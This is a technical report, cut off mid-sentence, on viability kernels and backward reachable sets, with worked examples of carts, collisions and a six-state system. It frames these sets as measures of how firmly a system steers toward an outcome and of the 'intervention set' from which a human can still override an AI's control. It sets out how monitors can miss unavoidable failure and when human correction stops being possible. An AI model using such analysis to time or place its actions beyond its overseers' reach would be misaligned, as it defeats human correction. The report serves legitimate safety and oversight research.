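# Reachable sets and viability kernels as measures of goal-directedness and of the room for human intervention

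## What reachable sets and viability kernels are

A backward reachable set is the set of situations from which a system can reach a chosen outcome. A viability kernel contains the situations from which the system can stay within chosen limits forever. Both come from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, and people have applied them to aircraft, robots, fisheries and epidemics. They also offer a way to measure how firmly a system steers toward an outcome and how much time a person has left to correct it.

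Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and the driver can only brake, which slows the car by at most 8 metres per second every second. The car needs 25 metres to stop. If the driver brakes fully from 26 metres away, the car stops a metre short of the wall. At 24 metres the car is still undamaged, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. Under full braking the car hits the wall two seconds later at 4 metres per second, so the driver can still reduce the speed of the impact.

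Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, define it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. LaValle's planning textbook, in *The region of inevitable collision*, notes that the region of such states grows with the square of the speed, so the same car at 40 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop. The region extends beyond the obstacle because the car has momentum. For a vehicle that moves only while its control moves it, the region is just the obstacle.

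### States, controls and disturbances

A state contains all the information needed to predict what can happen next. The car's state consists of its distance to the wall and its speed, because a distance of 24 metres is harmless at walking pace but can be too short to stop in at higher speeds. The state space is the set of all states in the model.

With time counted in steps, the dynamics are a rule f that gives the next state:

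x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

Here u(t) is the control, the input chosen by the party whose ability we are assessing, and d(t) is the disturbance, which includes every input that party does not choose, such as a gust, another driver's actions, or an error in the model. Each comes from a fixed set of allowed values, and the analysis usually assumes the worst disturbance. A policy π is a rule that sets the control for each state or history. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2), ….

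The analyst also picks a target set T of states to reach and a constraint set K of states the system must stay in. Any state outside K counts as failure. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there exists", ∀ means "for every", and x is the starting state. The formulas leave out the disturbance until it is needed.

### Reaching a target

The states from which the system can be in the target at exactly step n are

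{ x : ∃ u(0), …, u(n−1) with x(n) ∈ T }

and the states from which it can get there within n steps are

{ x : ∃ u(0), …, u(n−1), ∃ t ≤ n with x(t) ∈ T }

Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* calls the set for an exact time a reach set and the set for a whole interval a reach tube. Many authors use "backward reachable set" for either, but this report uses it only for the reach tube, which covers every time up to a deadline. The distinction matters for safety because two aircraft can pass too close in the third minute and be well apart in the fifth, and a check of the fifth minute alone would miss this failure.

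The capture basin drops the deadline and adds the constraint. It contains the states from which some control reaches the target in finite time without leaving K on the way:

{ x ∈ K : ∃ u, ∃ t with x(t) ∈ T and x(s) ∈ K for all s ≤ t }

Names for this set vary. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* calls it the "viable-capture basin" and uses "capture basin" for the set defined without the constraint. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls it a "reach-avoid set".

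### Staying within bounds

The viability kernel contains the states from which some control keeps the system in K forever:

Viab(K) = { x : ∃ u(0), u(1), … such that ∀ t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ K }

The limits can concern more than physical safety. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, modelled hake and anchovy off Peru and set a minimum stock and a minimum catch for each species. A state in this model is viable if the fleet can keep catching at least the minimum of each species every year without driving either stock below its minimum.

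Being in the viability kernel guarantees only that the system can stay within the limits the analyst specified. LaValle's textbook gives the example of a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. Most people would say the car is trapped, but a kernel defined by collisions alone would include it, because it can avoid colliding forever by standing still.

If the whole target lies inside the viability kernel, then so does its capture basin. *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, 2016) proves this by joining two controls, one that reaches the target and another that keeps the system in K from there. Without that condition the conclusion fails, because a system can reach its target at a point from which no control can keep it in K.

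Replacing "some control" with "every control" gives the invariance kernel:

Inv(K) = { x : ∀ u(0), u(1), … and ∀ t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ K }

A system that starts in one of these states stays within bounds however badly anyone steers it. A car moving toward a wall is never in this set if the driver is free not to brake, but it is in the viability kernel if it is far enough away to stop in time.

The robust viability kernel brings the disturbance back. It contains the states from which a policy can keep the system in K whatever the disturbance does:

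{ x : ∃ π such that ∀ d(0), d(1), … and ∀ t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ K }

The formula uses a policy instead of a fixed list of controls because a policy can respond to disturbances, as a driver who sees a skid can correct for it. The resulting set can depend on whether the control or the disturbance is chosen first within each step. Much of the literature calls this set the discriminating kernel.

Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara (2017), in *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*, computed a robust viability kernel for the 2013 dengue outbreak in Cali, Colombia. The state is the infected share of mosquitoes and of people. The control is the daily mosquito death rate, which fumigation can set between 0.0333 and 0.05. The disturbance is a pair of infection rates that may change every day within a given range. The constraint is that no more than 0.001% of people are infected on any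 of 60 days. They compared three ranges of infection rates, the first a single known value and each of the others containing the one before. A wider range can shrink the kernel but not enlarge it, because the policy must work for more possible infection rates. They found that the kernel computed without uncertainty was highly sensitive to variation in these rates.

The result covers only sixty days, so a state that passes may still fail on day 61. A small robust kernel may also result as much from pessimistic assumptions about disturbances as from weak control. Here the infection rates are allowed to take their worst values every day, a scenario the paper describes as unlikely.

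### One boundary from two sides

Let F, the failure set, be everything outside K. A state of K lies outside the viability kernel when no control keeps the system in K forever. That is the same as saying that every control brings the system into F at some time:

K \ Viab(K) = { x ∈ K : ∀ u, ∃ t with x(t) ∈ F }

An analyst can find the same boundary by starting from the limits and finding the states from which the system can stay within them, or by starting from failure and working backwards to the states that cannot escape it. Mitchell (2015), in *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations*, writes the viability kernel over a finite horizon as the complement of a backward reach tube of the failure set. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) relies on the same relation.

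The tube of states from which some control can reach failure is easy to confuse with the tube of states from which every control leads to failure, but the first is much larger. Removing the first from the state space leaves the invariance kernel, while removing the second leaves the viability kernel. An engineer who confuses the two tubes will either judge every car on the road unsafe or approve one that is about to crash.

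The "must" set also has to cover a whole interval of time. Suppose a walker has to cross a road and can start crossing now or wait one time step first. Going now puts the walker on the road at step 1, and waiting puts them there at step 2. Checking each step separately would miss this unavoidable danger, because at each step one of the two choices keeps the walker off the road. This is why Mitchell's proof that a safe control exists uses the tube.

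Working forwards from the starting states can also fail. In Mitchell's example, a point moves right at unit speed, and the control can move it up or down at no more than unit speed. The point starts between positions 0 and 2, at a height between −2 and 2, and an obstacle fills positions 5 to 7 and heights −4 to 4. From position 2 and height 0, the point needs four units of time to clear the top of the obstacle but reaches the obstacle in three. The backward tube of unavoidable collision is a wedge in front of the obstacle with its tip at position 1. It overlaps the starting region, which correctly shows that the region is unsafe. The forward version collects the places that, for every control, can be reached from some starting point. This set ends at position 4 and never touches the obstacle, so the region would be wrongly classified as safe. The error arises because the starting point may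 differ from one control to another, whereas a collision is unavoidable only if the same starting point leads to it under every control.

### A six-state example

A system with six states is small enough to work out by hand. State 6 is failure, so K = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. From state 1 the controller can choose 1 or 2 as the next state, from 2 it can choose 1 or 3, and from 3 it can choose 4 or 5. State 4 leads only to 5, and 5 only to 6.

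To find the viability kernel, start with all of K and strike out every state that has no next state left on the list. Then repeat:

Vₖ₊₁ = { x ∈ Vₖ : ∃ u with f(x, u) ∈ Vₖ }, starting from V₀ = K

| Round | States on the list | Struck out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | leads only to 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | leads only to 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | leads only to 4 or 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | none | 1 can stay at 1, and 2 can go to 1 |

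The kernel is {1, 2}. After k rounds the list holds the states from which the system can last at least k steps, so no round removes a viable state. Once a round changes nothing, every remaining state has a move to a state on the list, so the system can stay there forever by making such moves. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues use this stopping rule for their fishery. They show that if neither stock shrinks when it is at its floor and the fleet takes the minimum catch, then, under mild conditions on how fishing affects growth, one round gives the kernel.

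At state 3, failure is already unavoidable, even though state 3 and both of its possible next states are within bounds. A monitor that checks for failure now, or even one step ahead, would detect nothing wrong. The control chosen at state 3 affects only whether failure comes in two steps or three. State 2 is the last point at which the choice of control can prevent failure.

The invariance kernel is empty, because a bad choice of controls can take the system from any state to 6. The capture basin of {4} is {1, 2, 3, 4}, but a system that goes from 1 to 4 loses its ability to survive along the way. If a disturbance can push the system from 2 to 3 whatever the control does, state 2 drops out and the robust kernel is {1}. If the disturbance can also force a move from 1 to 2, the robust kernel is empty.

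### Where the ideas come from

According to *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011), Jean-Pierre Aubin began developing the theory in 1976 as an attempt to put the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. "Chance" became a rule that allows several directions of motion from each state, and "necessity" became the requirement that the state remain in K. Aubin and colleagues had economies and living things in mind as much as machines. Economies and living things have to adapt to scarcity or to an environment, and may have no single objective to optimise. Control engineers had independently arrived at a closely related idea. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* (Frankowska and Quincampoix, 1990) points out that a viability domain, a set in which the system can remain, is what engineers call a "controlled invariant set".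 The viability kernel is the largest closed viability domain inside K.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grew out of differential games, in which two players with opposed aims steer one system in continuous time. Bansal and colleagues illustrate it with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One aircraft's steering is the control, and the other's is the disturbance. The backward reachable set holds the positions from which the second aircraft can bring the two within five miles of each other, whatever the first does. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) proved that such a set can be found by solving a partial differential equation. The solution gives each state a number whose sign shows whether the state is in the set.

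*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists five standard tasks for this method, including reaching a target by a deadline, staying within limits until a deadline, and reaching a target while staying within limits. These tasks correspond to finite-time variants of the sets defined above. In a lecture, Mitchell (2008) called the viability and Hamilton-Jacobi approaches theoretically equivalent, though they represent the sets differently and have different guarantees.

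### Steering and intervening

All of these sets describe what some control could achieve, but a running system follows one particular policy. The policy's closed-loop basin is the set of states from which it reaches the target, or stays within bounds. Suppose the six-state system always moves to the highest-numbered state open to it. From state 1 it goes to 2, 3, 5 and then 6. Its basin for staying within bounds is empty because it fails from every start, even though two of the states are viable. Its basin for reaching state 6 contains all six states. We can then ask how robustly the system steers toward state 6, meaning how large a disturbance the policy would withstand and still get there.

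The other question concerns a person who can override the policy, so the human now chooses the control. The intervention set contains the states from which a human who starts to intervene now can still keep the system within bounds or bring it back. If the human can immediately take over every choice, and failure is irreversible, this set is {1, 2}. Under the policy above, a system that starts at 1 leaves the set after two steps, and nothing visibly goes wrong until two steps after that.

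## Choosing the states, the players and the target

The six-state system came with its moves and its failure state already listed. For a real system the analyst has to choose them, and different choices give different sets. A cart on a straight track is simple enough to show this. Its position is x and its velocity is v. Time is continuous, and x' means the rate at which x changes:

x' = v
v' = u + d

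The control u is a push with |u| ≤ 1, and the disturbance d is a second push with |d| ≤ D. The track runs from −1 to 1, and the cart fails if it runs off either end, so the constraint is |x| ≤ 1. There is no friction.

### What goes into the state

Like the braking car's state, the cart's state must include velocity as well as position, and here those two variables are enough. If the motor weakened as it warmed up, the state would also have to include the motor's temperature. Each extra variable greatly increases the computation needed to find the sets, so analysts try to leave out variables that don't affect the outcome.

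When a robot works from camera images, engineers may not know which variables to list as its state. They then often train a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and use that as the state. In the robot task of *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), an obstacle appears only in the camera image, so a safety filter can react to it only if the latent preserves it. A latent trained for planning, without safety labels, grouped almost every safe action with at least one hazardous action. A latent of 20 numbers trained only on the safety labels grouped fewer than half of the safe actions this way. When the filters using these two latents were set to miss the same share of hazards, the one using the safety latent refused about half as many safe actions. A poor choice of state can therefore cause needless refusals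 instead of accidents.

### The target and the limits

Aubin and colleagues recommend what they call an inverse approach, in which one first states a property and then finds the starting states from which at least one trajectory, or every trajectory, has that property. The alternative is to observe many trajectories and collect the properties they have.

Many filters for learned systems use a failure set that a classifier fixes during training, so engineers can compute the safe set once and test it before use. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets the user specify the failure set while the robot is running, by supplying an image of what to avoid. This covers hazards nobody anticipated, but the guarantee depends on how well the system judges similarity to the image.

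The exact wording of the task matters too. Hirsch and colleagues give an example with a point that moves according to x' = u + d, where the control u lies between 0 and 1 and the disturbance d between −1 and 1. The point starts at −2 and moves for four units of time. If the task is to enter the interval from −1 to 1, a constant d = −1 prevents it. If the task is to finish below 1, a constant d = 1 prevents it. But if either outcome counts as success, the disturbance cannot prevent success, because the point has to cross the interval to finish above 1. An analyst who computed the set of winning starting states for each task separately and merged the two sets would wrongly leave out −2.

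A smaller choice is whether the edge of a set counts as part of it. A cart that leaves the centre at speed √2 and brakes as hard as it can will stop exactly at x = 1, which counts as success under the constraint |x| ≤ 1. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, recommend the stricter convention for games against a disturbance, under which touching an obstacle's edge counts as a collision and touching a target's edge does not count as arrival.

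### Who chooses each input

The analyst can model any input other than the control as a fixed policy or as a disturbance. A fixed policy suits an autopilot whose rule the analyst knows, but the result holds only while the autopilot follows that rule. To model the input as a disturbance, the analyst needs to know only a bound on it, but the resulting set is smaller. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) uses a disturbance to make a calculation easier, splitting a system in two and treating the state of one part as a worst-case disturbance to the other. The resulting kernel lies inside the true one, so the estimate is cautious.

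The letters u and d therefore stand for roles, and the same two equations apply to four different questions. The last column of the table gives the highest speed at which the cart can leave the centre and stay on the track.

| Question | Set | u | d | Top speed from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the cart do? | viability kernel | any allowed push | none | 1.41 |
| What does it do under its present policy? | closed-loop basin | fixed rule u = −x | none | 1.00 |
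| What can it do whatever the gusts do? | robust viability kernel | any allowed push | gusts, D = 0.2 | 1.26 |
| What can a human do whatever the AI does? | intervention set | the human's push | the AI's motor, D = 0.9 | 0.45 |

Three of the speeds come from the stopping distance. Against the worst disturbance, the control can still slow the cart at a rate of 1 − D, so a cart moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2(1 − D)) to stop, and it has a distance of 1. The rule u = −x acts like a spring and swings the cart out to a distance equal to its starting speed, so any starting speed above 1 carries it off the track.

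The question has to be settled first because the answer determines whether a human could save a cart that leaves the centre at 1.1. Some control can keep this cart on the track, even in gusts, but under its present policy it runs off the end. A human pushing against the AI's motor could not save it. If the motor were stronger than the human's push (D above 1), the intervention set would be empty. If the human could switch the motor off, the top speed at the centre from which the human could save the cart would rise to 1.41.

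In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the gap between what a policy does and what other actions could achieve. They first check a trained controller by computing where it can take the system. Where the check fails, they look for a replacement action that leaves a safe action available in every state that might follow, and so on for as many steps as needed. If they find none, they go back a step and try again, because the mistake may have come long before the failure.

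### Who moves first

Suppose the control u and the disturbance d can each be only −1 or +1, and the target is u + d = 0. If the controller knows d before choosing u, it can always reach the target by setting u = −d. If it must choose u first and d can depend on that choice, then d = u always prevents it from reaching the target. In symbols, "∀d ∃u: u + d = 0" is true and "∃u ∀d: u + d = 0" is false, although the system and the target are the same.

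If both sides choose at once, the game is equivalent to matching pennies, in which two players each call heads or tails and one of them wins if the calls agree. According to *Dicey Games* (2026), the best either player can guarantee is a win with probability 1/2, by choosing at random. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) notes that choosing at random wins with probability one if the players may keep trying. But no fixed number of rounds makes a win certain.

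Hamilton-Jacobi reachability normally lets the disturbance move last. The control may depend on the state and the time, and the disturbance may also depend on the current control (*RAnGE*, 2024). Bansal and colleagues explain that the guarantee has to cover the worst possible gust for whatever the pilot does, which doesn't mean that a gust really reacts to the pilot. The disturbance cannot use the control's future moves. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) contrasts this rule with an older analysis in which a pursuer may know the evader's whole future path, a much stronger advantage.

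For the cart the order makes no difference to the top speeds. Near the right-hand end the best control is a full push left and the worst disturbance is a full push right, and neither depends on the other. If p measures how much extra velocity to the right helps, then

max over u of min over d of p(u + d) = min over d of max over u of p(u + d) = |p|(1 − D)

This equality is Isaacs' condition. *Optimal Control and Dissipativity of Linear Hermitian Matrix-Valued Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that the game has the same value in both orders when this condition holds. The pennies game also adds u and d, but success there requires them to cancel exactly, so the best choice of each depends on the other.

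### Acting without knowing the state

All four sets in the table assume that whoever acts knows the state. Suppose an operator knows that the cart is at the centre moving at 1.2, but not in which direction, and gets no further readings. Both possible states are in the viability kernel, so each has a safe sequence of pushes, but no sequence is safe for both. Any push affects both states in the same way, so the two possible positions move apart at 2.4 per unit of time. After 0.84 units they are more than 2 apart and cannot both be on the track.

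The analyst therefore has to ask which sets of possible states are safe. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) defines its winning regions this way, for systems with hidden states that must reach a target. It shows that if a policy wins from a set of possible states, some policy also wins from any smaller set inside it, so ruling out possible states never makes a winning set losing. The difficulty is the number of sets, since even the six-state system has 63 non-empty ones.

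*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to fly through one of two doors in a wall, at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. It gets one height reading, from a beacon that is either 1 too high or 1 too low, and it never finds out which. A reading of 1.5 means a height of 0.5 or 2.5. The robot can still always succeed. It remembers the reading, adds its own later moves, and steers the total to between 1 and 2, which puts its true height within one door or the other. It has to remember the reading because no later observation gives any information about its height.

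A safety filter can fail badly if it treats an estimate of the state as the true state. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) simulated a small flying robot passing an obstacle in worst-case wind with only an estimate of its position. When they applied a filter computed for exact states to the estimate, the robot collided in 70.8% of 2,000 runs because the filter intervened too late. They then computed a new filter that treated the uncertainty as part of the state and unexpected sensor readings as a disturbance. With this filter and a generous allowance for error, the robot had no collisions.

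### How long, and how surely

A deadline suits a task that ends, such as a landing, but the analysis can miss a failure just after the deadline, as it could with the sixty-day limit in the dengue model. Kresse and colleagues certify a controller up to a stated number of steps, and claim that it is safe forever only if every state reachable at the next step is also reachable at the current one.

The guarantee can cover every allowed disturbance or only a stated share of outcomes. Covering every disturbance requires a bound on how large disturbances can be, and some noise has no bound. If gusts follow a bell curve, for example, an arbitrarily strong one is always possible. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) combines the two approaches. In its model, random noise acts on the system alongside a worst-case disturbance,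 and the control minimises the probability of ending in the bad set.

A probability of failure also needs a stated time period. Paudel and Borquez prove that, under their assumptions about the estimate, their system is outside the failure set with probability at least 0.989 at each moment. They do not prove that it stays outside for a whole run with that probability. If the risk were 1.1% at each of 100 independent moments, the chance of at least one failure would be about 67%.

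### Set-up errors and how they show

When a variable is missing from the recorded state, earlier states help to predict the next one. If the analyst records only the cart's position, the same position and push can lead to different next positions, and the previous position helps to tell which. Pure noise would also make the next position vary, but earlier positions would not help to predict it. Statistical tests for missing variables use this difference.

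The error is harder to see when the states are learned. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and trained a filter to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With an ordinary camera, which cannot detect temperature, the filter failed in 85% of trials. With a heat camera added, it failed in none of 20 trials. The usual accuracy score revealed little of this problem. A classifier using the ordinary camera labelled 87% of moments correctly, but only 63% when safe and unsafe moments were given equal weight.

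The same team also tested a case in which the failure is visible on camera but cannot be predicted from the images. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. With full bottles, the camera-only model rated a spill unlikely before more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this error occurred for only one movement.

If an analyst chooses the target after watching the behaviour, any system will look successful. For example, an analyst might see a cart standing at x = 0.3 with its motor off and decide that 0.3 is its target. This fits everything observed so far, but if the analyst moves the cart to 0.4, it stays there instead of returning to 0.3. Another sign of this mistake is that the target changes each time the behaviour changes. Writing the target down first and testing it on new starting states helps avoid the mistake,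 although people can still disagree about which frame of reference to describe the target in.

If the disturbance bound is too low, the system can fail from states classified as safe. With D = 0.2, a cart leaving the centre at 1.2 should stop within 0.9. If gusts reach 0.5, it may need 1.44 and run off the end. The analyst can catch the error before a failure, because v' − u gives the disturbance at every moment, and one reading above 0.2 disproves the bound. In the flying-robot simulations, Paudel and Borquez cut their allowance for estimation error from three standard deviations to two, and collisions rose from none to 1.55% of runs.

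Raising the bound has a drawback too, because the filter then intervenes more often than it needs to. In another of their simulations, a car steered past an obstacle using a beacon that became less accurate with distance. A fixed margin large enough for the worst case prevented every collision, but the filter overrode the car 49% of the time. When the margin varied with the actual uncertainty, the filter still prevented every collision and overrode the car 29% of the time.

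## Computing the sets for small systems

The cart's top speeds came from a formula for its stopping distance. Most systems have no such formula, so analysts compute the sets numerically. The result can be exact when the system has finitely many states, but it is usually an approximation when the system is continuous. An approximate safe set that is slightly too large can do more harm than one that is much too small.

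### Removing states round by round

In the six-state system, each round struck out the states with no move to a state still on the list. With a disturbance, a state stays only if some control keeps the next state on the list whatever the disturbance does:

Vₖ₊₁ = { x ∈ Vₖ : ∃ u ∀ d, f(x, u, d) ∈ Vₖ }, starting from V₀ = K

A cart that moves in whole steps makes a slightly larger example. Its position and velocity are whole numbers from −3 to 3, which gives 49 states, and any value outside that range counts as failure. Each step adds the velocity to the position, and the control changes the velocity by −1, 0 or 1. There is no disturbance yet.

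| Round | States on the list | Removed | Example of a removed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 12 | position 3, velocity 1: the next position is 4 |
| 2 | 37 | 6 | position 1, velocity 2: it arrives at 3 with velocity 1 or more |
| 3 | 31 | 2 | position −2, velocity 3: it arrives at 1 with velocity 2 or more |
| 4 | 29 | 0 | |

Every round except the last removes at least one state, so if K has n states, the algorithm stops within n rounds.

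It also returns the largest possible set, by the same argument as in the six-state system. If some policy can keep the system in a set W inside K whatever the disturbance does, each state in W has a control that leads back into W, so no round removes that state. The final list therefore contains every such W, and it is itself such a set. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) gives the general reason. These operations are monotone, meaning that a larger input set never gives a smaller output set, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a largest solution exists.

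A simple program tries every control against every disturbance in every listed state. For the whole-number cart, the first round takes 49 × 3 = 147 checks. If each round removes only one state, the total number of checks grows with the square of the number of states. A faster program records how many safe controls each state has left. When it removes a state, it updates the counts only for states that can lead there, so it handles each possible move once. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the computation then takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

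The final list also provides a policy, which allows any control that keeps the next state on the list. At position 2 with velocity 1, the only such control is −1. At position 0 with velocity 0, all three controls are safe.

A disturbance can now also change the velocity by −1, 0 or 1. If the control is chosen before the disturbance, the kernel is empty, because the disturbance can set the cart moving and then cancel any control that would slow it. If the control is chosen after the disturbance, it can cancel each push, and the seven states at rest remain in the kernel. The order did not affect the continuous cart's top speeds, but it matters here because a control chosen first cannot respond to the disturbance until the next step.

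With infinitely many states, the procedure may never stop. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) and *GenSys* (2021) apply it to infinite state spaces and get an exact answer only if it terminates. One example where it doesn't terminate is a system without control that doubles its state at every step, x(t+1) = 2x(t), and must stay between −1 and 1. After k rounds, the states left on the list form the interval from −2⁻ᵏ to 2⁻ᵏ. Only 0 is viable, but infinitely many other states remain on the list after every round.

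### The cart's exact kernel

The continuous cart also has infinitely many states, but its kernel can be worked out by hand and then used to check numerical methods. Suppose there is no disturbance and the cart is moving right at speed v. Under full braking it stops after a distance of v²/2, and any weaker braking takes it further. Once stopped, it can stay where it is forever. The kernel is therefore the set of states with |x| ≤ 1 and

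x + v²/2 ≤ 1 when v ≥ 0
−x + v²/2 ≤ 1 when v ≤ 0

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses the same formula for a limit on one side and describes it as the safety constraint combined with the minimum stopping distance.

Nagumo's theorem makes it enough to check the edge of the set. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that a system can stay in a closed set exactly when, at every edge point, some control moves it inward or along the edge. On the curved edge where x + v²/2 = 1, this sum changes at the rate v + vu. The rate is zero for u = −1 and positive for any other push, so a cart on this edge has to brake fully. On the left-hand edge, a cart with v > 0 is already moving inward.

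To find the area, take a velocity v between 0 and 2. The viable positions run from −1 to 1 − v²/2, a length of 2 − v²/2. Adding up these lengths and doubling for the carts moving left gives

Area = 2 ∫₀² (2 − v²/2) dv = 16/3

With a disturbance of size D below 1, the stopping distance rises to v²/(2(1 − D)), as before. This shrinks every velocity on the edge by a factor of √(1 − D) and leaves the range of positions unchanged:

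Area(D) = (16/3) √(1 − D)

| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the kernel | 5.33 | 4.77 | 3.77 | 2.67 | 1.69 | 0.53 | 0 |

A disturbance three quarters as strong as the control (D = 0.75) halves the kernel's area. As D increases, the area shrinks slowly at first and then steeply, so an error in estimating D matters most when D is close to 1. An analyst who assumes 0.9 when the true value is 0.99 gets a kernel about three times its true size.

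At D = 1 the disturbance can cancel all braking, so only carts at rest can be kept on the track, and the kernel shrinks to a line with no area. When D is above 1, the disturbance can set any cart moving and drive it off the track, so the kernel is empty. If the control can change only at fixed time steps, the kernel vanishes slightly before D reaches 1, because the disturbance can build up some speed before the control responds. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives bounds on the disturbance size that empties a kernel and tests them on a cart of this kind.

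### Putting a continuous system on a grid

Applying the removal procedure directly to continuous space can fail at the first round. A cart at x = 1 that is moving right leaves the track under every control, so the procedure removes that edge point. But the kernel is closed, meaning it includes its edges, so the procedure must then add back the edge of what remains, which restores the same point. Frankowska and Quincampoix show that this version can return K at every round. They instead remove a small ball around each such point, with a radius chosen so that every state in the ball also leaves K under every control. They prove that the remaining sets converge to the kernel.

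Patrick Saint-Pierre's algorithm, published in *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994), instead turns the continuous system into a finite one. It divides time into steps of length ρ, replaces space with a grid of points, and then removes states as before.

The next state rarely falls exactly on a grid point. If the algorithm required an exact match, nearly every state would seem to have no next state, and the list would end up empty. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, therefore thicken the dynamics by treating every grid point within a small distance of a possible next state as a possible next state too.

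This tolerance can cause the computation to count a nonviable state as viable. Suppose the time step and grid spacing are both 0.1. A cart at x = 1 with velocity 0.4 moves to 1.04, and the nearest grid point is 1. On the grid, the cart stays at 1 forever and counts as viable, although the real cart has left the track.

Refining the grid and the time step ρ together avoids this problem if the grid is refined fast enough. For dynamics that change gradually from one state to the next, like the cart's, the distance to the nearest grid point must shrink at least as fast as ρ². For the cart with ρ = 0.1, that distance can be at most 0.01, so rounding can hide a velocity of about 0.1. The hidden velocity falls towards zero as ρ shrinks.

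Under these conditions, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre prove that the grid kernels converge to the true kernel. As the grid is refined, the grid kernels come arbitrarily close to every viable state and eventually exclude any state outside the true kernel. *Some Algorithms for Differential Games with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) proves convergence for games between a control and a disturbance. For a related set, *Approximating Backstop Viability Kernels* reports that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n on a grid with n points per dimension, or 1/n² with a more refined approximation of the set's boundary.

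Knowing that the approximation converges gives little information about the error on any particular grid. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) notes that Saint-Pierre's approximation generally includes some non-viable states. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, a grid kernel may be too large in some places and too small in others. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) guarantees that the grid kernel lies inside the true kernel of the thickened dynamics, but these dynamics allow the car small jumps that a real car cannot make.

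### The safety value function

A kernel classifies each state as safe or unsafe. The safety value function adds by how much. Let h(x) be the margin to failure, which is negative outside K. For the cart, h = 1 − |x| is the distance to the nearer end of the track. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the control makes that smallest margin as large as possible. It satisfies

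V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The smallest margin occurs either now or later, and the control u can influence only later margins. If there is a disturbance d, a minimum over d follows the maximum over u. The kernel is the set of states where V ≥ 0.

We can compute V for a finite system by starting with V = h and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, V gives the largest minimum margin achievable over k steps, and the states where V is nonnegative are those the removal algorithm has not yet removed.

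The starting point matters because the equation can have several solutions. In the six-state system, let h be 1 in states 1 to 5 and −1 in state 6. Then V = −1 everywhere satisfies the equation, but it is wrong because states 1 and 2 are viable. Starting from h gives the largest solution, which is the correct one.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to obtain a single solution. Without a disturbance, their equation is

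V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{ h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The solution provably approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. Neural networks trained with this method closely reproduced the exact kernel for a cart with D = 0.5.

For any γ below 1, though, discounting raises the value and can enlarge the kernel. If h is 1 before failure and −1 afterwards, a state from which the control can delay failure for at most k steps has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive from k = 7 onwards, so a state looks safe even if failure is unavoidable after seven steps. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 69 steps.

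Randomness can cause a similar error. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version that averages V over the possible next states. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, even though one run in ten fails.

In continuous time the equation becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Write V(x, τ) for the best smallest margin over the next τ units of time, so that V(x, 0) = h(x). Then

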